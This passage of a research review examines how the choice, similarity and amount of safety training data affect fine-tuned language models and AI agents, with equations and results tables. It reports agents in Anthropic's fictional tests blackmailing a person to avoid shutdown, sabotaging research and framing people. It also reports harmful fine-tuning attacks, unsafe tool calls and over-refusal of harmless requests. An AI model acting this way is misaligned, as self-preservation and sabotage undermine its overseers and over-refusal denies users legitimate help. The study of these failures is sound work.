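| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |

In three of the eight rows, the difference shrank during fine-tuning. The least similar examples may have been better safety data for these models, whatever task they were fine-tuned on next. Only Llama 2 7B started with almost no difference in safety, and its differences after fine-tuning were the smallest on average.

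The similarity measure is doubtful too. Hsiung and colleagues adapted it from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), which used it to find harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. On GSM8K maths problems, the measure ranked the examples the wrong way round. Fine-tuning on the 100 problems most similar to harmful data gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 least similar.

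On the other hand, the experiment may understate the effect of similarity when it uses 5,000 safety examples. There were only 7,774 examples to choose from, so the 5,000 most similar and the 5,000 least similar must have at least 2,226 in common.

Without safety mixing, Llama 2 7B was safer on all four datasets after training on all 7,774 examples than after training on only the 5,000 least similar. With safety mixing, it was safer on all four after training on the 5,000 least similar.

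A later test gave evidence against selecting dissimilar data. In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data with harmful examples and tested TaskVary, a method that picks the safety examples least similar to the user's data. Their own method lowered the harmful score by an average of 3.54 points compared with random selection and 15.14 points compared with TaskVary. If both averages cover the same tests, TaskVary was about 11.6 points worse than random selection.

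### Before fine-tuning or during it

Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data used to train a model before fine-tuning. Paraphrase and SafeStyle instead add matched safety examples to the task data, so the model continues to train on the right responses while it learns the task. A simple model shows why similarity could do harm in the first case and help in the second.

Suppose the probability of refusing an input with features $x$ is $p=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$, and the right response $y$ is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With the usual logarithmic loss, one training step on input $x_1$ changes the loss on input $x_2$ by about

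$$\Delta \ell_2 \approx -\eta\,(p_1-y_1)(p_2-y_2)\,(x_1\cdot x_2).$$

Let $x_1$ be a training input and $x_2$ a harmful request in deployment. Training on $x_1$ raises the loss on $x_2$ if $x_1$ is a harmless task example and lowers it if $x_1$ is a safety example. Both effects are proportional to $x_1\cdot x_2$, which measures how many features the two inputs share. Greater similarity therefore increases both the damage from task data and the protection from safety data.

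As a numerical example, we can reuse the earlier model of harmful requests for poems, but with $s=1$ now marking short instructions like those in Alpaca. As before, $a=-4$, $b$ is the weight on harm, and $c$ is the weight on style.

If every early safety example is a short instruction and the ordinary conversations are not, harm and style predict refusal equally well, so training raises $b$ and $c$ equally, say to 3. If the safety examples and ordinary conversations instead share another style, training raises only $b$, say to 6. Both models refuse 88% of harmful short instructions. But the model whose safety examples resemble Alpaca's also refuses 27% of harmless short instructions, compared with 2% for the other, so fine-tuning on Alpaca initially pushes against its refusals 15 times as hard.

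| Safety data | $b$ | $c$ | Refusals of harmful short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, before fine-tuning | 3 | 3 | 88% |
| Similar, after fine-tuning on the task alone | 3 | 0 | 27% |
| Similar, after fine-tuning on the task with matched safety data | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Dissimilar, after fine-tuning on the task alone | 6 | 0 | 88% |

Matched examples help during fine-tuning because harmful and harmless inputs share the same style, so the model can fit both only by relying on whether an input is harmful.

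Experiments with real models support the view that timing matters. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), fine-tuning on GSM8K left Llama 2 7B with an attack success rate of 66.0%. Two methods that revisit earlier safety data during fine-tuning kept the rate below 2%.

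However, revisiting safety data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral 7B on three tasks in turn, adding 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers to every 5,000 task examples. Attack success fell by an average of 51.1 points from its original level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 53.4 points on a difficult test set. When they instead trained the model to keep its original output probabilities on the same 500 examples, attack success fell by 5.4 points and these refusals rose by 5.1.

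None of these experiments compares using the same examples, chosen for similarity to the fine-tuning data, before fine-tuning and during it. Hsiung and colleagues did use safety mixing, but with general examples not matched to the task.

### Forgetting, narrow data or conflicting responses?

One possible explanation for the results of Hsiung and colleagues is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes parameters that an old task relied on. Research suggests that forgetting should be greatest when the two tasks are moderately similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) varied the similarity of two image tasks by mixing data from the first into the second, and found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derived a similar result for linear regression with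 enough spare parameters.

The forgetting explanation predicts that random safety data will do worst if they have intermediate similarity to the task. They did worst in only 7 of the 48 comparisons across all four models, although 5 of those 7 were among the 8 comparisons that used Alpaca without a defence. The test is weak because even the most similar safety examples might have only intermediate similarity to the task.

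A model may also appear to forget its safety training while retaining what it learned. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its attack success rate from zero to 85.7%. Starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate to 34.9% without further training, and training on 10 safety examples brought it back to zero. Fine-tuning seems to have overridden the refusals without erasing what the model needed to produce them.

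A second explanation is that the most similar safety examples have too little variety, so the model learns to refuse only a limited range of requests. If so, the model should be less safe even before fine-tuning, as three of the four models were. Similarity should also stop mattering if the similar and dissimilar sets were equally varied, but the researchers didn't test this.

The damage could also come from conflicting responses, with safety data teaching refusal and task data teaching compliance on similar inputs. The context-overlap theorem addresses this kind of conflict, but it bounds only the loss of task performance. If conflict were the main cause, similarity should matter most when the fine-tuning data contain answers to harmful questions. Yet across the four models without added defences, the average difference was 4.6 points for the harmful answers and 7.9 for SAMSum, whose conversation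 summaries have little in common with harmful questions. Fine-tuning on the harmful answers often pushed harmful scores above 75%, which may have left less room for similarity to make a difference. A better test would keep the fine-tuning inputs the same and change only the responses.

### A deliberate mismatch in prompts

The idea that a mismatch can preserve safety is older. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K with or without a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful and safe. They then tested each version with and without a safety prompt on maths problems and 400 direct harmful requests.

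| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in deployment | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% |

Both mismatched versions were safer than both matched ones. The best strategy was to fine-tune without the safety prompt and deploy with it, though this slightly lowered maths accuracy. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time under this strategy, compared with 27% when using the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and deployment.

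The mismatch that helped was between the task data and deployment, so this result doesn't count against matching safety data to deployment. Fine-tuning had taught the model to comply in one prompt format, and changing the format in deployment seems to have weakened that effect. But a mismatch alone wasn't always enough, since safety still fell noticeably when Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with one safety prompt and deployed with another.

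The same study shows why safety data may need to match deployment inputs. Adding 2,483 general safety examples to GSM8K cut attack success on direct requests from 11% to 0.25% when the model had no safety prompt at either stage. Lyu and colleagues then tried 100 requests that began like GSM8K problems and ended by asking for a harmful social media post. The original model answered 4% of these harmfully. After fine-tuning, it answered 22% harmfully without the safety data and 14% with it. The added examples were mostly single-sentence requests, so they didn't cover this format. Using the safety prompt only at deployment reduced the rate to 5%, or 4% when the safety data was also added. Lyu and colleagues didn't try adding safety examples styled as maths problems.

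### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

He and colleagues looked for harmless task examples that weaken refusals. Their more reliable method used gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example would move the model's parameters. They scored each example $z$ by

$$\langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle,$$

where $g(z)$ is its gradient, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for 10 harmful questions with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same questions with safe responses. A high score means that training on the example should make harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones.

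He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca. The attack success rate was 66.5% with the highest-scoring examples, 13.0% with random ones and 3.8% with the lowest-scoring ones. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%. Similarity to harmful answers alone did not identify the most damaging examples. When they left out the comparison with safe responses, the lowest-scoring examples led to a higher attack success rate (53.1%) than the highest-scoring ones (46.6%).

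Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths problems. Rewriting the responses in the random set as lists raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 13.0% to 55.5%. He and colleagues suggest that such examples may teach a model to begin its response with something other than a refusal. Hsiung and colleagues later chose 100 list requests from Alpaca without comparing them with any harmful data, and reported that these weakened safety even more than He and colleagues' selection did.

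Avoiding the damaging examples has worked less well in newer models. Guo and colleagues applied a version of the gradient ranking to Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety gave an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random ones, so even these examples did a lot of damage. The loss of safety also depends on the starting model. *DataShield* (2026) found no obvious loss when Llama 3 was fine-tuned on Alpaca, but a severe loss for Qwen2.5.

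Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied the idea to Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses, then trained three small models on the rest. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 47.7% to 37%, with little loss of capability. Although the filter made no comparison with safe responses, it also beat a version of He and colleagues' method. This may be partly because the filter used gradients from whole examples instead of the first ten tokens of each response.

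## How much can a small matched set achieve?

A few dozen matched safety examples can be enough if a model already recognises harmful requests and only has to learn to refuse them in a new format. If it has to learn about each kind of harm separately, a set that small will miss most kinds. In experiments, a few hundred safety examples have usually cut harmful answers sharply, but larger sets have also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

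### Mixing a few matched examples with many plain ones

Suppose the tutoring company has 1,000 plain harmful questions with refusals and can afford to write 50 risky quiz items. It could train on the quiz items alone, or on both sets with the quiz items counting for more. Ben-David and colleagues analysed this choice alongside their bound on target error. They considered a model $\hat h$ that minimises a weighted average of its errors on the two samples:

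$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h).$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is the share of the total weight that goes to the target examples. Let $m_T$ and $m_S$ be the numbers of target and source examples, $m$ their total, $d$ the VC dimension of the model class, and $h_T^*$ the best model in the class for the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\begin{aligned}
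\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \le{}& \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}}\,\sqrt{2d\log(2(m+1))+2\log(8/\delta)} \\
&+ 2(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S,p_T)+\lambda\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The term with the square roots is the sampling error, which is large when most of the weight is on a few examples. The last term is the penalty for mismatch, which is zero when $\alpha = 1$.

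To find the best mixing weight, they drop the constants and logarithms. Writing $A$ for half the divergence plus the joint error, this leaves

$$\sqrt{d\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}\right)} + (1-\alpha)A.$$

If all the weight starts on the target examples and a little of it moves to the source examples, the sampling error falls at a rate of $\sqrt{d/m_T}$ and the penalty rises at a rate of $A$. Source examples are therefore worth including only if $m_T$ is less than $d/A^2$.

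Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with $d = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, values close to those in their product review experiments. The table applies their formula to 1,000 source examples.

| Target examples | Best share of weight on target examples | Weight of one target example relative to one source example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 91% | 5.2 |
| 3,130 or more | 100% | Source ignored |

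Above about 3,130 target examples, using any source data would make the bound worse, even if the supply were unlimited. Below that number, the best weight on the source data can be tiny but is never zero. The formula from Ben-David and colleagues therefore doesn't produce the second threshold they describe, a source sample size below which a developer should ignore the source data even if target examples are scarce.

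In the paper's tests on clothing reviews, the mixing weight that minimised the simplified bound also gave a low test error, and the best weight on the target rose with the number of target examples. The classifiers were linear, so the tests are weak evidence about chat models. A language model has a far larger $d$, and therefore a far higher threshold. Taken literally, the formula implies that the tutoring company should keep its plain questions in the mix, however many quiz items it writes.

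### What is a source example worth?

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, argue that bounds based on divergence can be too pessimistic, because they imply that source data can never bring the target error below a fixed level. They instead ask how quickly a low source error leads to a low target error. Let $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ be a model's excess errors, meaning its source and target errors above those of the best model in the class. The transfer exponent $\rho$ is the smallest number for which some constant $C$ satisfies

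$$e_T(h)^{\rho} \le C\,e_S(h) \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}.$$

If $C=1$ and $\rho=1$, a model with an excess source error of 1% has an excess target error of at most 1%. If $\rho=2$, the limit is 10%.

When the labels contain little noise, the lowest excess target error that any method can guarantee is roughly

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{m_S}\right)^{1/\rho},\ \frac{d}{m_T}\right\}.$$

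A developer could therefore do almost as well by ignoring the less informative dataset, but usually can't tell in advance which one that is. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that achieves this rate without knowing $\rho$. Among the models whose error on the target examples is close to the lowest possible, it picks the one with the lowest error on the source examples.

"Almost as well" allows for a constant factor, so mixing source and target examples can still help. Ignoring $d$, a set of $m_S$ source examples is equivalent to about $m_S^{1/\rho}$ target examples. If $\rho=2$, then 10,000 plain questions are equivalent to about 100 quiz items, and adding 50 quiz items brings the total to the equivalent of about 150.

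The better purchase depends on how low the error has to be. Suppose $\rho=2$, a plain example costs 10 cents and a matched one costs $5. Reaching an excess error of 10% takes about 100 plain examples ($10) or 10 matched ones ($50). Reaching 1% takes about 10,000 plain examples ($1,000) or 100 matched ones ($500). Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a way to buy growing batches of both and stop once either kind is sufficient, at close to the lowest possible cost. Their method needs a sample of unlabelled target inputs, which the tutoring company doesn't have before launch.

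Plain questions may also have no guaranteed value, because no finite $\rho$ exists if the class contains a model that makes no errors on plain questions but still answers every harmful quiz item. But $\rho$ can also be less than 1, in which case a model learns faster from source examples than from target examples. This can happen when the source has more inputs close to the boundary between the two decisions. In one such case, with $\rho=1/2$, 100 source examples reduce the excess error to about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for 100 target examples. Training on borderline requests could therefore help a model more than training on typical ones, even if the training set then matches deployment less closely.

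Most of these results assume the same model is best for both source and target. When this assumption fails, source data can raise the target error, which researchers call negative transfer. *Help Me Help You* (2024) introduces methods that avoid this automatically by adapting to how useful the source data turns out to be.

### Fifty examples and 200 kinds of harm

Suppose risky inputs come in 200 equally common kinds, such as forging prescriptions or stealing cars. The chance that $n$ random examples all miss a particular kind is $(1-1/200)^n$.

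| Random examples | Share of kinds missed | Number of kinds missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 156 |
| 200 | 37% | 73 |
| 500 | 8% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1 |

If all 200 kinds are equally common, a 95% chance of covering every kind takes about 1,650 random examples. A developer who can list the kinds needs only 200, one for each. The advantage is smaller with a budget of 50 examples, since choosing each from a different kind covers 50 kinds and random sampling covers 44 on average. In practice, some kinds are much rarer than others, so a random sample tends to cover the common ones and miss the rare ones, which may include the most dangerous.

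Rewriting questions in new formats doesn't add new kinds of harm. If a developer rewrites five harmful questions in 10 formats each, the 50 resulting examples cover at most five of the 200 kinds. The effective sample size doesn't measure this coverage, because it is 50 for any 50 equally weighted examples.

Small test sets have a separate limit. Suppose a model passes 50 independent tests drawn from deployment without a single failure. Its true failure rate $p$ could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is the solution of

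$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05.$$

Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Rewordings of the same request count for less because they aren't independent tests. If a developer runs 50 tests made up of five requests, each worded 10 ways, and the model treats every wording of a request alike, the developer has effectively run only five tests. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate could be as high as 45%.

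### Why can a small set be enough?

The coverage calculation matters most if the model learns about only one kind of harm from each example. A pretrained model may generalise much further. In the earlier model of harmful requests for poems, the refusal probability depended on one feature for harm and another for style. If a chat model already recognises all 200 kinds of harm, it may only need to correct the weight on the quiz format, and quiz items about a few harms could be enough. If it doesn't recognise them, it needs a separate weight for each kind and an example of each. These cases correspond roughly to $d=1$ and $d=200$ in Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula. With 50 matched examples, $d/m_T$ is 2% in the first and 400% in the second.

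Some evidence suggests that models can detect harmful content and still produce it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an early base model, LLaMA 7B, on ordinary instructions with no added safety data. The model usually disagreed with hateful claims when asked for its opinion, but wrote arguments for the same claims when told to. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found similar evidence in chat models. Partway through a harmful answer, a linear classifier could detect the harm from the model's internal state, provided that the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn and read the state there. The signal became clearer as the answer got longer.

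The most extreme result comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then trained them 10 times on a single refusal of a request to bypass security checks. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
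| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One example can't have taught the models about all the harms in the test. Mistral and Qwen ended only slightly safer than they began, which suggests that the example mostly restored refusals they had already learned. The researchers explain this by arguing that safety training moves the parameters in only a few main directions, which are nearly opposite to those of harmful fine-tuning. However, finding the example took more information than one example provides, because they chose it from 256 candidates with a procedure that compared the repaired model with the original on harmful prompts.

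Restoring refusals is easier than extending them to a situation the original training left out. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) is an early test of the harder task. It used 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, training placed the refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat for 10 passes over the set, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's own answers to them.

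After this training, the model continued 2.8% of harmful answers when the researchers supplied the first five tokens, down from 42.1%, and 4.5% when they supplied 40, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. So a few hundred examples were enough to extend refusal to a very unusual kind of input, in line with the results for 50 SafeStyle examples and for 1% mixes of Paraphrase data.

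The same recovery training appeared to protect the model during later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the model with recovery training had an attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. But raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps gave much of this protection without any safety data. It lowered the attack success rate to 3.8% for the original model and 0.6% for the model with recovery training.

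### When the model has to learn something new

Small sets should work less well if the model's earlier training data lacks the information needed to recognise a harm. Suppose criminals start making a new drug from an ingredient that the data describes only as an industrial solvent. Training on fifty refusals about familiar drugs, in any format, wouldn't teach the model that questions about this solvent can be risky. The developer would need examples about the solvent itself, or training text that explains the danger.

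Teaching judgement may also take more examples. Whether a model should give the highest safe dose of a sedative depends on who is probably asking and what the developer allows. A set of refusals only shows when the model shouldn't answer, so it also needs examples of similar requests that the model should answer.

These two predictions are less well tested than the prediction that a few examples can restore or extend refusals. None of the experiments above used harms that the model couldn't recognise. A direct test would compare two sets of 50 examples in the same new format, one about familiar harms and one about harms that first appeared after pretraining. Researchers would then measure how often the model refuses other requests about each kind of harm.

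### How many examples did experiments need?

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. They checked by hand 50 responses to malicious instructions from a model trained without the safety examples, and 44 were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. The base model had no earlier safety training to restore, so compared with the one-shot result, this is stronger evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse.

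The study also includes a fairly clean test of matching. The researchers rewrote harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", as instructions and paired both versions with the same responses. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions did. Because the responses were the same, better refusals can't easily explain the difference. An even mix of the two also made models safer than questions alone, which fits the idea that a developer can keep plain examples alongside matched ones.

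In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) repeated the dose experiment with Llama 2 7B and compared ways of choosing the safety examples. The table gives attack success rates for random examples and for a method that uses only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm. Without safety data, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added to 20,000 instructions | Random | Balanced refusals |
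|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The number of examples mattered more than which ones were chosen. By interpolation, 150 balanced refusals worked about as well as 200 random examples. Selection made little difference with 500 or more examples, when random ones already covered most of what the model needed. These results come from general safety data, so they don't show how many matched examples a developer would need.

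The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. That reduction matches the result for 100 examples, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%.

### Which few examples should a developer choose?

Pham and colleagues found that a safety dataset can contain refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness the most. With 150 examples, balancing the categories reduced the attack success rate from 27.4% to 23.4%, and balancing them while using only refusals reduced it to 20.4%.

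DataRx, the selection method from Zhang and colleagues, also takes account of what the model already does. It first averages the model's internal states for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers, giving a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$ at each layer $l$. If $f^l(x,y)$ is the internal state for prompt $x$ with response $y$, and the model has $L$ layers, the refusal score is

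$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\big(f^l(x,y),C_r^l\big)-\cos\big(f^l(x,y),C_c^l\big)\right].$$

DataRx then ranks each safety example by

$$R(x,y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x,y_{\text{model}}),$$

where $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the response in the dataset and $y_{\text{model}}$ is the model's own response. A high value means that the dataset refuses a request that the model currently answers.

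The earlier comparison of DataRx with Paraphrase used roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per task, and the choice mattered much more there than it did for Pham and colleagues. The table repeats the average attack success rates given earlier for Llama 3 8B and adds those for two other selection methods. Without safety data, the rate was 20.2%.

| Selection method | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
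| Longest responses | 50.2% | 53.7% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Balanced refusals | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

With BeaverTails, most of the improvement over random selection probably comes from removing bad responses, since training on balanced refusals achieves about two-thirds of that improvement. One low-ranked example pairs a question about how to slip an insect into someone's food with a response that isn't a refusal. Even with Aegis, a better dataset, training on the longest responses made the model far less safe than using no safety data.

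Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to target the model's weaknesses. They ranked examples either by the refusal score of the dataset's response alone or by the gap between the two scores, and used the top 100. Ranking by the gap instead lowered Llama 3's attack success rate from 3.4% to 0.7% with Aegis, and Mistral's from 45.4% to 40.2% with BeaverTails. This fits the theoretical result that inputs near the decision boundary can be more useful for training than typical ones. For matched data, it suggests rewriting more requests than the set will include and keeping those that the model still answers.

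### Over-refusal and repeated training

Larger safety sets often make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues' model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose with the size of the set, while each extra example improved safety less. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data in a maths dataset, safer models generally refused more harmless requests.

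A likely reason is that a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse based on words like "kill" or, with matched data, based on the format. Harmless examples that share these features help correct this, but they take up part of a small training set.

Developers can also train on a small set many times, as in the one-shot and safety-recovery experiments. This strengthens the effect of each example without covering any new kinds of harm. Fifty examples repeated 20 times have the same total weight as 1,000 examples used once, but a random sample of 50 still misses 78% of the 200 kinds. The model may also memorise the examples instead of learning a general rule.

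More examples don't prevent overfitting if they cover too narrow a range of risks. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, increasing the share of Aegis data raised the attack success rate, and they suggest that the model had overfitted to the few risks covered. A developer can check for this by testing the model on kinds of harm that the training set leaves out.

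## Does matching the deployment scenario make AI agents safer?

Safety training that uses only chat data doesn't always prevent an agent from misbehaving, and adding agentic situations to the data can help. But a close match with the deployment scenario isn't always necessary or sufficient. In experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, training on 10,000 near-copies of a test had only a small effect until the researchers improved the reasoning in the responses. A much smaller set of chats in which the model gave users well-reasoned advice worked about as well as the improved set.

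### How an agent's inputs differ from chat

An agent is a language model that can act as well as reply. It acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out, for example to send an email or delete a file. Its input usually begins with a system prompt, in which the operator sets its role and goal, followed by descriptions of the tools and then a growing record of the agent's actions and their results. A risky input can therefore run to thousands of words without containing a harmful request. The risk may come from an email the agent has read, or from a goal that it could reach more easily by breaking a rule.

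The right response is often different too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be one of the least safe things to do. In another example, a user asks an agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it shouldn't delete important files. Training on a set of refusals doesn't teach an agent to send the firefighters or to keep the important files.

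A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched versions of the same requests, some written for plain chat and some for a model with tools. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions. Among harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B. Command R's figure is low partly because it made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had already found that refusals in text don't reliably carry over to tool calls.

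The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the format. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most models, and it did so mainly by stopping them from using tools at all.

### Why did Claude 4 misbehave?

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that placed AI agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent that faced shutdown could blackmail the person responsible by threatening to reveal an affair. Models from several companies sometimes did so, including Claude 4.

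Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The first was that safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and the second was that it had spread from training on other skills. The third was that safety training had left a gap, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

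Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model's general idea of an AI. Training the underlying base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

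The evidence against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning made a smaller model behave better, and took this as evidence that neither safety training nor skills training had caused the problem. But those runs used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about skills training. Good data can also offset a problem that had some other cause, so the improvement doesn't prove what caused the problem.

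Domain adaptation theory predicts that it can be dangerous for safety training to miss some deployment inputs, but it doesn't predict how a model will behave on those inputs. For a pretrained model, that depends on what it learned before safety training.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training data that closely matched the tests. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. The average rate of misaligned behaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

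Next they improved the responses by generating them with an added instruction in the system prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of simply ignoring the chance to misbehave. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%.

The third dataset, in which Claude advises users facing dilemmas, looked much less like the tests. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold but discusses safeguards and who should decide.

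| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | Not stated | 19% |

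The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as many tokens. They also led to better behaviour on a broader automated assessment than either set of near-copies (30 million and 85 million tokens).

Training a model on near-copies of a test can make the test less useful as a warning of misbehavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on the near-copies.

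Independent tests are consistent with this. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 new workplace scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in 0.2%. The two models differ in many ways, so the training data may not explain the difference. Sonnet 4.5 also had the third-lowest rate of the ten, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62.1%, so training on near-copies didn't leave it unusually unsafe.

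### Was it the inputs or the responses?

The researchers changed the responses as well as the inputs, so the advice data doesn't show that matching inputs is unimportant. They generated each advice response with an instruction to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Claude then rewrote the response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this rewrite, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

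The 19% result may even count in favour of matching. Both those responses and the near-copies that reached about 3% came from a model with a helpful instruction in its system prompt, and neither set went through a final rewrite. The matched near-copies did far better. This comparison isn't clean either, because the instructions differed and the matched set was probably about ten times as large. A fair test would use equal numbers of near-copies and advice chats, with responses produced in the same way.

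The small effect of the first near-copies is still puzzling, since the training and test scenarios were so similar. One possible reason is that the model had little to learn from them. Kutasov and colleagues describe these responses as on-policy, meaning that the model in training wrote them itself. Filtering then removed the misaligned ones. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the model's distribution over responses and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability that a response is safe, the filtered distribution is $q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)/p_{\text{safe}}$ for safe responses and zero for the rest. The divergence between them is

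$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log p_{\text{safe}}.$$

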